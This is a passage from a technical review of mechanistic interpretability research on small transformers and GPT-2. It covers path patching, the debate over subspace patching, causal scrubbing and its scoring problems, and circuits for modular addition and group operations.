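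They made three altered versions of each prompt, replacing the answer in the definition, the other arguments in the definition, or the arguments in the docstring. They patched from these into the original prompt, first the whole residual stream at each layer and position, and then individual heads. This gave them a route:

- Head 1.4 copies the identity of "size" in the definition to the comma after it, and head 2.0 copies it from there to "files".
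- Head 1.4 also copies the identity of "size" in the docstring to the end of the prompt.
- Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use these two signals to find "files" and copy it into the prediction.

Head 1.4 therefore does two different jobs in one prompt, which someone who looked at only one position would have missed.

The patching also missed two heads that the researchers considered essential, because the relevant inputs to those heads were the same in every version of the prompt. One of them, head 0.4, seems to give head 1.4 information about which docstring line is the most recent. The evidence for this is quite good. Swapping head 0.4's attention patterns at the two documented arguments reversed head 1.4's preference between them, whereas swapping the model's ordinary position information hardly affected it.

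To test the circuit, Heimersheim and Janiak patched every head except eight. Accuracy was 42%, compared with 56% for the full model and 17% for chance, so the eight heads kept 64% of the full model's accuracy above chance. Adding three more heads raised accuracy to 58%, slightly better than the full model. As in the IOI study, leaving out heads that hurt performance can raise the score. Removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%.

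The final test also covered only the list of heads, because it left every connection among the eight intact, including those outside the proposed route. Heimersheim and Janiak listed a stricter test of the connections as future work. They also did not know how head 1.4 switches between its functions, or what several of the other heads do.

In the comments under the post, one author said they had made nearly all the plots in both patching directions and published those that contained all the information. Another comment describes a mistake caused by the choice of prompt, in which they had replaced the word "param" with "arg" without realising that the model treats "param" specially.

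### The greater-than circuit

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) also tested the connections between components. Hanna and Liu did the work in REMIX, Redwood's winter programme. They prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. They measured the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones, which averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts.

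For the patches, they changed the last two digits of the starting year to 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, many of which are invalid. Working back from the output, they found four MLP layers, 8 to 11, and seven attention heads that bring the starting year to the end of the sentence. Two of these heads, 9.1 and 8.8, also explained most of GPT-2's behaviour on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' number prompts.

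Path patching separated direct effects from indirect ones. Patching MLP 8's direct path to the output reduced performance by 14%, while patching its paths through later MLPs reduced it by 39%. For MLP 10, the reductions were 56% and 16%. MLP 8 therefore mostly prepares information for other layers, while MLP 10 mostly raises the probability of valid years directly.

In the final test, the real starting year could affect the output only through the circuit's paths, and everything else received 01. The score was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. The reverse test, with 01 in the circuit and the real year everywhere else, gave −36.6%, meaning the model preferred invalid years. This reverse test makes the case for the circuit considerably stronger, and the docstring study did not run one on its whole circuit.

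Hanna and colleagues could not say how the MLPs compare the numbers. Their most promising clue was that the activations entering these layers arranged the starting years in numerical order, but removing the dimensions that held this arrangement made little difference. Even erasing all the information about the year that a linear method could read from the heads' outputs only lowered the score from 81.7% to 64.7%.

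No single neuron makes the comparison, because each neuron raises or lowers a fixed pattern of years, and the right pattern depends on the starting year. In MLP 10, the ten most important neurons together produced a rough version of the comparison.

They also tried the circuit on other prompts. With everything else ablated, it recovered 98.8% of performance on a reworded sentence about years and 88.9% on one about prices. On a rising list of years it recovered only 67.8%, or 90.3% after they added another MLP and two more heads. When a prompt gave the year something ended and called for the year it started, GPT-2 still wrongly predicted a later year, using the same circuit. When the prompt used "is smaller than" to compare two years, GPT-2 repeated the given year and relied on other components.

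Hanna and colleagues left open whether the MLPs compare numbers or look up memorised lists of later years. The name "greater-than" therefore suggests more understanding of number than the experiments support.

### A patch that works through a dormant route

Researchers who think of features as directions may want to patch only one direction within an activation. To patch from prompt A into prompt B along a direction v of length 1, they measure how far each activation extends along v and copy only that amount:

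patched activation = activation on B + (extent on A − extent on B) × v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching activations along a direction can change the output as intended even if the model does not normally use that direction. Makelov and Lange did the work in the MATS programme.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input through three hidden units:

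hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

Only the third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is zero for every input. Patching along the direction v, which combines the first two units equally, from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5.

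The patch works because v includes both the first unit, which differs between the inputs, and the second unit, which affects the output. The difference in the first unit determines the size of the change, and because the patch moves the activation along all of v, it changes the second unit too. Patching either unit alone would not have changed the output.

MLP layers provide plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations cannot affect the output. A feature that only passes by the layer in the residual stream will usually still change the activations in those dimensions, and an optimiser can combine that change with a direction that does affect the output.

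Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in the IOI task. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Movers that read their position signal, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. The team used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it has the desired effect. They then removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the relevant later computation, and repeated the experiment in the residual stream for comparison:

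| What they patched | Fall in logit difference, MLP | Fall in logit difference, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

A fall of more than 100% means that, on average, the model scored the wrong name higher than the right one. In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on the disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. Overfitting is unlikely to explain this, because the team tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates.

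The same thing happened when GPT-2 XL recalled facts. This may explain why an earlier study could edit a fact by changing MLP layers that did not seem to store it.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledged that the IOI result could also arise if the MLP contained two meaningful directions that normally cancel and the patch disturbed one of them. They thought this was unlikely to happen in every layer that a signal passes through. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with a stronger effect than the original. A successful patch of this kind therefore cannot by itself show that the MLP learned anything about names.

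### Whether to call it an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who included the developers of DAS, objected to the word "illusion". They argued that activations from real inputs often vary in directions that later layers ignore, and that a faithful description of those activations may include such directions. On this view, a direction is not spurious just because part of it is disconnected.

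They argued that the test for illusions would reject even the third unit in the toy network, which plainly carries the signal. Patching along that unit from 5 into 1 gives 5, but removing its disconnected part and patching along what remains gives only 1.8.

This calculation follows Wu and colleagues in using the remaining part at its own length, which is less than 1. If one rescales it to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say Makelov and colleagues' code does, the output is 5 again and the third unit passes. But the supposedly illusory direction then passes too. The toy network has only one output, so only one direction is left after the disconnected part is removed, and the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones. It can in a real MLP, which has hundreds of outputs. Makelov and colleagues had themselves called the distinction artificial in the toy case, because redescribing the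 hidden units swaps the roles of the two directions.

Wu and colleagues also objected that patching along the MLP direction made GPT-2 output the other name only 4.2% of the time, which they considered a failure to find any structure. They correctly pointed out that the logit difference can fall by half without mattering, for instance when a probability drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. But on the IOI task, GPT-2 typically gives the correct name a much higher probability than the other name. Starting from a typical logit difference of 3.5, a fall of 46.7% reduces the odds from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had already argued, reasonably, that three components with effects of this size would change the answer.

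The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues said a direction fitted this way would probably not generalise, and that its success shows little about how the model recalls facts. They recommended training on many examples and testing on separate ones.

The two teams agree on much of the evidence, and both place the name-position signal in the residual stream. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, patching along a trained direction changed the answer as intended about 70% of the time in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% of the time in the MLP.

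The remaining disagreement is partly about what an explanation should describe. Wu and colleagues think the unusual patches reveal facts about how a network represents information. Makelov and colleagues want to know which components the model uses when nobody intervenes, and the random-weights result seems to rule out relying on the output alone to answer that question. They recommend patching a direction in the residual stream, which the signal cannot bypass, and separately checking which components write to that direction and which read from it.

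## Causal scrubbing: testing a whole explanation at once

A list of important paths shows where information travels in a model, but not what the information is. Researchers often make claims about both, such as that one attention head compares the numbers of opening and closing parentheses and passes the result to the output. In December 2022, Redwood Research published causal scrubbing, a method for testing all the claims in an explanation together.

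Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* presents its method as a systematic alternative to the ad hoc checks researchers had been using. The researcher works out which changes to the model's activations should be harmless if the explanation is right, makes as many of them as possible at once, and measures how well the model still performs.

### The model, the explanation and the swaps

The researcher first writes the explanation in a form that a program can test. This requires a graph of the model's computation, a smaller graph of the explanation, and a mapping from each node in the explanation to a node in the model. The researcher may redraw the model's graph, for instance by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as it still computes the same outputs. If no node in the explanation maps to some part of the model, the researcher is claiming that part is irrelevant.

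Causal scrubbing tests only whether inputs that are equivalent under the explanation are interchangeable in the model. If a component checks whether a number is above 3, its activations for 5 and 8 should work equally well. The mapping does not specify how an activation encodes a value.

In the post's main example, a model receives three numbers and has to determine whether the first or the second is above 3. According to the explanation, component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component D outputs "yes" if either check succeeds. Component C is irrelevant. Suppose the input is (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "yes". The algorithm works backwards from the output:

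1. It draws a random input for which D should also output "yes", such as (8, 0, 4).
2. A now has to match (8, 0, 4), whose first number is above 3. The algorithm draws another input with this property, such as (4, 1, 9), and gives A the 4. The other two numbers should not matter to A, so they come from an unrelated input, (2, 9, 3). A therefore runs on (4, 9, 3).
3. B has to match (8, 0, 4) too, so its number must not be above 3. The algorithm draws (9, 2, 6) and gives B the 2, with the other numbers from (1, 5, 8). B runs on (1, 2, 8).
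4. C runs on any random input, such as (0, 3, 1).

If the explanation is right, A's check succeeds, B's fails, and D outputs "yes". The model still gives the right answer for (5, 6, 7), although no component has received any of those three numbers. B's check would have succeeded on the original input but fails here, so the swaps also test the claim that D needs only one success.

Suppose someone wrongly explains A as checking whether the first number is even. The algorithm could then replace the 8 with a 2. A's real check would fail because 2 is not above 3, B's check would fail as before, and the model would output "no". Over many inputs, such errors would raise the loss and count against the explanation.

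In a larger model, the algorithm repeats these steps through every layer of the explanation. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by the same eight researchers (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues), describes the result as a quantitative test of what information each part of a model contains and how the parts combine it. The method produces a single score for the whole explanation because it makes every swap at once.

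### Loss recovered

The researchers expressed the score as a percentage:

loss recovered = 100% × (randomised loss − scrubbed loss) / (randomised loss − intact loss)

The scrubbed loss is the model's average loss after the swaps. The randomised loss is the loss when the relevant outputs come from unrelated inputs, so they no longer help predict the answer. The score is 0% if the scrubbed loss equals the randomised loss and 100% if it equals the intact model's loss, but it can fall outside this range.

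An explanation can score 100% by claiming almost nothing. If someone claims only that the whole model matters, the algorithm can't swap anything that would change the answer, so the loss stays the same. A more specific explanation allows more swaps, so it has more ways to fail. Researchers therefore need to consider the score alongside how much the explanation claims, but the post gives no way to measure this.

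### The parenthesis checker

One of the first tests used a three-layer transformer, with two heads per layer, that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has as many opening parentheses as closing ones and never closes one that it hasn't opened. The model classified 99.99% of randomly generated strings correctly.

The team had already studied this model by other means and believed that three heads passed the important information to the output. In their account, two heads checked whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses were equal, and the third checked the nesting at every position. This explanation recovered 88% of the loss. The score rose to 93% when the team added that the two counting heads also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis. They noted that the 88% result alone would not have shown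 that anything was missing.

They then added claims about how these heads get their information. Redwood Research reported how the score fell as the explanation became more detailed:

| What the explanation specifies | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the three heads check | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Also how the counting heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Also how the nesting head gets its information, but not the counting heads | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
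| Both | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The claim was that the counting heads rely on a first-layer head that computes the proportion of open parentheses. When the researchers gave the counting heads this head's output from a random string, the explanation still recovered 84%. The 88% score is only four percentage points higher than the score for this version, in which the first-layer head conveys nothing useful, so it is weaker evidence for the claim than it sounds.

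The nesting head presents the opposite problem, because small errors in the explanation can have a large effect. This head detects violations anywhere in the string, and the algorithm draws a separate replacement for each position. If each replacement has a 1% chance of wrongly looking like a violation, the chance of at least one false alarm across 40 positions is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. An explanation that is 99% right about each position would then make the model reject about a third of balanced strings.

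A more serious problem emerged after publication. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so guessing a 26% chance of balance for every string would give a loss of 0.573. The most detailed explanation did much worse, with a loss of 1.22. The randomised loss was 4.30 because shuffling the labels makes many of the model's very confident answers wrong. With the constant guess as the baseline instead, the 93% becomes 48% and the 72% becomes −113%.

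The researchers acknowledged in a comment that they should have included this comparison. They still considered the explanation meaningful, because the scrubbed model stays very confident and log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. They expected the scrubbed model to do much better than a constant guess if its outputs were rescaled to suit its new error rate. The accuracy figures give this reply some support, since the scrubbed model was right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74%. Tao Lin, who had written the software for the research, replied that nobody else should be expected to care about such numbers without very extensive justification.

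One of the experiments also showed that a score can rise for a bad reason. When the researchers split the nesting head's input at each position into several parts and drew these from different strings, the loss recovered rose from 77% to 84%, even though the more specific explanation should have been harder to satisfy. Mixing the parts had apparently removed some of the false alarms. The researchers did not count this as an improvement, because the explanation also allowed all the parts to come from the same string, and drawing them that way brought the score back down.

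### The standard account of induction heads

Redwood's other test was on induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. Such a head determines where to attend by comparing a query computed at the current position with a key computed at each earlier position. It then copies information, called the value, from the positions that match. In the standard account, the query and the value come directly from the tokens at their positions, while the key comes from a first-layer head that records the preceding token.

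The model had two layers of eight heads each and no MLPs, like the one in the path patching study. The researchers chose a set of tokens after which induction is often useful and measured the loss on the token that followed each one in ordinary web text. The intact model had a loss of 0.160. When they replaced the outputs of two induction heads with outputs from other text, the loss rose to 0.213. The percentages below are shares of this 0.053-nat gap.

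| Account of the induction heads | Queries | Keys | Values | Everything together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the first-layer heads' average attention to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leaves four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
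| Replaces three of those heads with a simple rule for queries and drops the exemption for keys | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

In each row, the score for everything together is close to the product of the other three. For the standard account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36, and the measured score is 35%. Even if each of the three parts scored 90%, the whole explanation would probably score only about 73%.

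The refinements add some details that the standard account omits. First-layer heads often attend to the current token, which predictably changes its representation, and the induction heads seem to rely on this change. The induction heads also seem to match several recent tokens instead of one. Three first-layer heads attend to earlier copies of the current token, so their attention patterns vary greatly between texts even when their outputs hardly change.

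The researchers preferred the last account in the table, which recovers 86%, to the one before it, which recovers 91%. In the 91% account, they left the head that records the preceding token and the three heads that attend to copies running normally, without specifying what any of them did. In the 86% account, they treated the three copy-attending heads, when computing queries, as if each attended only to the current token. They took the remainder, meaning the difference between this approximation and the heads' real output, from other text. They also allowed more swaps for the keys. The 86% account therefore makes definite claims about heads that the 91% account leaves unexplained.

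The 89% figure in the introduction to the detailed write-up comes from a further refinement in its appendix. The head that records the preceding token behaves unusually around certain quotation marks, after "a" and "an", and in a few other cases. Allowing for these exceptions raised the score from 86% to 89%.

The researchers had asked some of the people who did the best-known work on induction heads to predict the standard account's score, and their guesses were roughly right. A reader who knew only the standard account might not have expected such a low score, and might have guessed something near 100%. Path patching later gave a similar result, 28.2% for the simplest account, on a different measure.

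### A stricter test of the IOI circuit

Alexandre Variengien, who helped find the IOI circuit, later tested it with causal scrubbing at Redwood. The circuit's faithfulness score in the original study was 87%.

In Variengien's more lenient test, every path in the circuit could also pass through any MLP layer, because the original study had not examined those layers. The scrubbed model had an average logit difference of 1.85, or 50% of the intact model's. A stricter test preserved only direct interactions between heads in the circuit, but let inputs reach the circuit by many routes. The logit difference fell to 0.83, or 22% of the intact model's.

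The results varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points in the lenient test and 64 in the strict one. Each test used 100 sentences, so the averages are uncertain by only about 6 points. But if the logit differences follow a bell curve, the scrubbed model gave the wrong name the higher logit on roughly 19% of sentences in the lenient test and 35% in the strict one. The intact model does so less than 1% of the time. Variengien suspected that different names trigger different mechanisms in GPT-2 small.

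Variengien gave two reasons for the gap between these scores and the original 87%. The original study had replaced activations with averages, which seems to do less damage here than replacing them with activations from other sentences. It had also tested a list of heads, so any head in the circuit could affect any later one, whereas causal scrubbing lets information travel only along the proposed paths.

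These results made Variengien less confident in the circuit, though not enough to strongly question the original claims. Variengien still thought the circuit was probably one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the behaviour, but that many other paths matter and cannot be described succinctly. This seems fair, since the original 87% supports the claim that these heads can do most of the task when all connections between them remain. The newer results show that the diagram of how the heads work together is much less complete.

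### Is 50% a good score?

A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, one of the eight authors, most regretted misunderstanding the scores. Shlegeris had initially taken the results to mean that existing explanations were seriously incomplete, but had become agnostic: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." Shlegeris would have been inclined to call an explanation with a score of 95% basically correct. Explanations with scores of 20% or 50% might be good enough for making AI safe, or too incomplete to be of much use.

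Shlegeris suggested using the score as a guide while searching for explanations, then judging the results by what people could do with them. For example, an explanation might help someone find inputs that make the model fail, or tell apart two mechanisms that produce the same answer. Similarly, researchers train language models by minimising next-token loss but judge the finished models largely by whether their writing is useful.

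In a later review of the post, Shlegeris drew a much more negative conclusion. Shlegeris still considered loss recovered by far the most reasonable measure of an explanation, but saw the main contribution as negative results about interpretability: induction heads are not the simple circuit that many people had claimed, and the results for IOI were mediocre. Shlegeris doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. Redwood abandoned interpretability research a few months after these experiments, partly because of them.

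Neel Nanda welcomed causal scrubbing when it came out but worried that it set the bar too high for calling something a circuit. He and Shlegeris returned to the question a year later, in the LessWrong dialogue by Greenblatt and colleagues. Nanda argued that some of the lost performance might come from "clumsiness in our ablations" rather than from an undiscovered mechanism. Any replacement of activations can disturb the scale of the residual stream, or separate two heads that normally cancel each other. Shlegeris saw no reason to assume this, since an explanation wrong in some important way would produce the same drop.

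Later work on self-repair supports Nanda's general point, because ablations do have such side effects. But they probably don't explain most of the shortfall for induction heads, since better accounts raised the score from 35% to 86% with the same kind of replacement. Part of this gain may have come from allowing fewer swaps, but the accounts also identified specific things the heads do.

The two also disagreed less about induction heads than their language suggests. When Shlegeris said that induction heads don't exist, he meant that the induction hypothesis doesn't explain any heads well. Nanda had never claimed that these heads do only induction, and saw them mainly as evidence that models have more structure than one might have feared. Shlegeris guessed that replacing the heads with a program that did strict induction might recover 10–20% of the loss, and Greenblatt thought this was about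 right given the causal scrubbing results.

Their deeper disagreement was over how much of a model's performance an explanation must recover to be useful. Like Lawrence Chan, Greenblatt worried that an explanation could recover a high percentage and still leave out the abilities that matter most. Greenblatt roughly estimated that losing 2% of GPT-4's advantage over very simple word statistics would reduce it to the level of GPT-3.5, and therefore suggested a target of about 99% for large models.

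Nanda found this argument compelling but doubted that explanations always need to reach 99%. GPT-4's advantage may come mostly from a few places where it gets something right and GPT-3.5 doesn't, and researchers could study those places directly. Shlegeris proposed a test along these lines, in which researchers would choose a task that a large model does much better than a small one and see whether an explanation can recover 80% of the difference. The percentage would be far easier to interpret because the baseline would be a working model instead of random outputs. Shlegeris expected the attempt to fail, and Nanda was not very optimistic either.

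The parenthesis results also support changing the baseline, since the same loss can be scored as 72% or −113% depending on the baseline. Scores are more informative when used to compare explanations of the same behaviour with the same baseline. The rise from 35% to 86% for induction heads shows that the newer explanation captures much more of what the heads contribute, though nobody knows whether 86% is enough.

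### Wrong explanations that pass

Redwood's researchers emphasised that a high score doesn't prove an explanation right. One reason is that features are often correlated. If the strings in the dataset that start with a closing parenthesis are exactly those that end with an opening one, swapping inputs can't show which feature a head detects. If the correlation is strong but imperfect, naming the wrong feature lowers the score only slightly, as when the first version of the parenthesis explanation scored 88%.

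Parts of a model that work against the behaviour can also hide other omissions. Suppose a model's logit difference of 3 is the sum of 3 from one mechanism, 1 from another, and −1 from a head that reduces it. An explanation that includes only the largest mechanism predicts the full 3 and looks complete, although it omits the other two. The Negative Name Movers in the IOI circuit are real examples of such heads.

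Drawing two activations separately can even make a model look better than it should. If two terms each have a variance of 1 and always rise and fall together, their sum has a variance of 4. If the algorithm draws them from different inputs, the variance of the sum falls to 2. When that variation is harmful noise, the scrubbed model performs better than it would have if the two terms had stayed together, which makes the wrong explanation look more accurate.

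In 2023, a group that included Jérémy Scheurer tested causal scrubbing on small artificial programs for which they knew the right explanation. The method worked well on one program, which added four digits in a fixed order. The group tested explanations with all 24 possible orders, and those that differed more from the real order generally had a higher scrubbed loss. The right explanation had a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled answers.

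Causal scrubbing could not distinguish between explanations that describe different ways of computing the same answer. For positive numbers, 1/x is less than 1/y exactly when x is greater than y, so a program that checks the first condition passes the test for an explanation that describes checking the second. A Redwood researcher replied that the explanation was not specific enough, and that the test would, for instance, reject an explanation that listed the steps of one sorting method if the model used another. The group accepted this but warned that researchers easily forget the distinction when one way of computing something seems obvious.

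They also found wrong explanations that passed despite implying different answers from the model's. This happened when the swaps lowered the loss on some inputs and raised it on others, leaving the average unchanged. In the example with three numbers, suppose the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9 and A really checks whether the first is above 5, but the threshold in the explanation is still 3. The intact model then wrongly answers "no" when the first digit is 4 or 5 and the second is 3 or less, which happens on 20% × 40% = 8% of inputs.

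Under causal scrubbing, the first digit should be above 3 and the second should not be in 60% × 40% = 24% of cases. In a third of those cases, A receives a 4 or a 5 and its check fails. The scrubbed model is therefore also wrong 8% of the time, but on different inputs. The loss recovered is 100%, and the test does not detect that the threshold is wrong. This could not happen if the intact model made no mistakes, because any new errors would raise the loss.

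Comparing the two models' outputs on each input would expose the problem. Redwood's researchers mostly preferred the average, so that explanations would not have to account for noise. They favoured adding an adversary that chooses the most damaging swaps the explanation allows. In this example, the adversary could give A a 4 whenever the explanation calls for a number above 3, which would raise the error rate from 8% to 24%.

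Some explanations are impossible to test because the dataset contains no suitable replacements. Redwood's researchers gave the example of a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317, which is probably the only such text in a large collection. The algorithm also requires exact matches, so if a component measures how positive a review is on a continuous scale, the algorithm will not swap in a review that is almost equally positive.

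Causal scrubbing also makes only changes that should preserve the behaviour. Its closest academic relative is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Researchers using causal abstraction can also make changes that should alter the output, then check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. The IOI study's most convincing evidence about the S-Inhibition Heads came from this kind of test. When a reader suggested adding such tests to causal scrubbing, Redwood's researchers were interested but worried that the changes might put the model in states it never normally reaches, in which case a correct explanation could fail the test.

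### Why few researchers adopted it

Causal scrubbing can be slow because the algorithm visits each important component once for every path from it to the output. If each component depends on two earlier ones, the number of paths doubles with every layer, reaching 1,024 after ten layers. Testing the full explanation of the parenthesis checker required combining up to 51 different inputs to produce one answer, in a model with only six attention heads. Redwood released its software, but one of its researchers advised newcomers to write their own because using the existing code was probably not worth the trouble.

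Shlegeris thought researchers also had little incentive to make the effort, since the method tends to make their explanations look bad. They were not very focused on checking whether their explanations were faithful, and Redwood had not persuaded many of them that a low score revealed an important failure.

A reply to Shlegeris's review pointed out that researchers had used causal scrubbing fairly successfully on many very small models, including one trained on modular arithmetic. The reply agreed that the method's consistently low scores were part of the reason for its limited use. Causal scrubbing also helped inspire the automated circuit search described in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. That search needs only a behaviour, a dataset and a measure of performance, so researchers can use it without first committing to an explanation that might fail.

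## Small models trained on exact tasks

A language model can receive too many different texts to test them all, so researchers test explanations on samples. Some avoided this problem by training small models on arithmetic. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 ways to pair two numbers from 0 to 112, and a computer can run a small model on all of them in seconds. The right answer is always known, and with so few inputs researchers can read each weight matrix as a table with one entry per number. The parenthesis checker also had an exact rule, but there were too many possible strings to test them all.

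### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113 (100 + 50 gives 37). The main model trained on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers and quickly memorised them. It learned to answer the other pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

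According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained model treats numbers as angles. One full turn brings it back to where it started, just as adding 113 does. The model picks a whole number k, called a frequency, and represents a by the sine and cosine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. It does the same for b and then combines them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

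Finally, it scores each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others, though sometimes only slightly. At frequency k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. At k = 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so the two scores add up to 2 for the right answer and about 0.01 for the wrong one. The main model used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

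The team first found that only six frequencies had any notable strength in the embeddings. Ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, then reproduced the weights connecting the neurons to the logits almost exactly. Sines and cosines of w(a + b) explained 93–98% of the variance in the neurons' activations along the ten corresponding directions. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a simple formula using a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance.

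These three lines of evidence describe the model without changing it. For the fourth, the team removed each of the 56 frequencies from the logits in turn. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss substantially, and removing any of the other 51 did no harm. Comparing the key frequencies with every alternative is a stronger control than comparing them with a random few. The team had identified the five from the weights, so the ablations could have contradicted their choice. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, presumably because the rest was noise. When the team removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27 nats, worse than the 4.73 nats for guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

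The explanation also helped the team understand grokking. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the model relied increasingly on the key frequencies, while its loss on unseen pairs hardly changed. The sudden improvement on those pairs came after the model had built most of the mechanism.

The account is least complete about how the neurons multiply sines and cosines. Replacing the 433 neurons' activations with the formulas raised the loss by only 3%, so the formulas are accurate, but they don't explain how neurons that only add and apply ReLU can multiply.

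Four more models, trained from different random starting points, used the same method, each with a different set of three or four frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites later work in which different training choices produced qualitatively different mechanisms. The evidence that these models add by rotation is excellent, but it doesn't establish that every network does.

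Knowing the mathematics of a task can also lead researchers to choose the wrong analysis. Models trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analysis, which used a Fourier transform suited to addition. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁷, which equals 3. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, the frequencies became sparse.

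### Two explanations of the same network

Addition modulo 113 is an example of a group, a set of elements with a suitable rule for combining any two of them. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, a MATS project, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) looked for a similar algorithm in networks trained on other groups. Their main example was the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other.

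Chughtai and colleagues replaced the rotations with matrices. Each rearrangement g has a matrix ρ(g), chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the rearrangements. In their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c:

score of c = trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c. When c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the earlier algorithm is a special case of this one.

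Chughtai and colleagues also used similar tests. Two sets of matrices, one 1×1 and one 4×4, accounted for nearly all of the embeddings and 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the part of the neurons' activations that matched the 4×4 product ρ(a)ρ(b) raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, while removing the parts the algorithm does not use had no effect. They found the same kind of structure in networks trained on seven groups.

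Ten months later, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a study led from EleutherAI, used the same setup but proposed a different algorithm. The researchers had noticed that the input to a typical neuron takes only a few distinct values. Suppose the first rearrangement moves object 1 to place *a*, and the second moves whatever is in place *b* to place 5. If *a* and *b* are the same, object 1 ends up in place 5.

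A neuron can check whether object 1 ends up in place 5 by adding two numbers. The first might be 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where the first rearrangement puts object 1. The second might be −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on which place the second rearrangement moves to place 5. The numbers cancel exactly when the places match, so if the neuron is active, object 1 is not in place 5. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed detects those. Similar checks for every object and place identify the answer. The set of all rearrangements that put object 1 in place 5 is an example of a coset, the term used in the paper's title.

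Stander and colleagues trained 128 such networks and removed every neuron that did not show this pattern, and accuracy stayed the same in 126. They also argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fitted their own account. For instance, the number of cosets that the right answer shares with another candidate correlates with the trace, so the logits would match the trace even if the network never multiplied matrices. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the trivial 1×1 case.

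They then altered the networks in ways whose effects their account predicted. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) repeated these interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no useful cosets, so the networks cannot be using the coset algorithm.

| Change to the network | Accuracy on rearrangements | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
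|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
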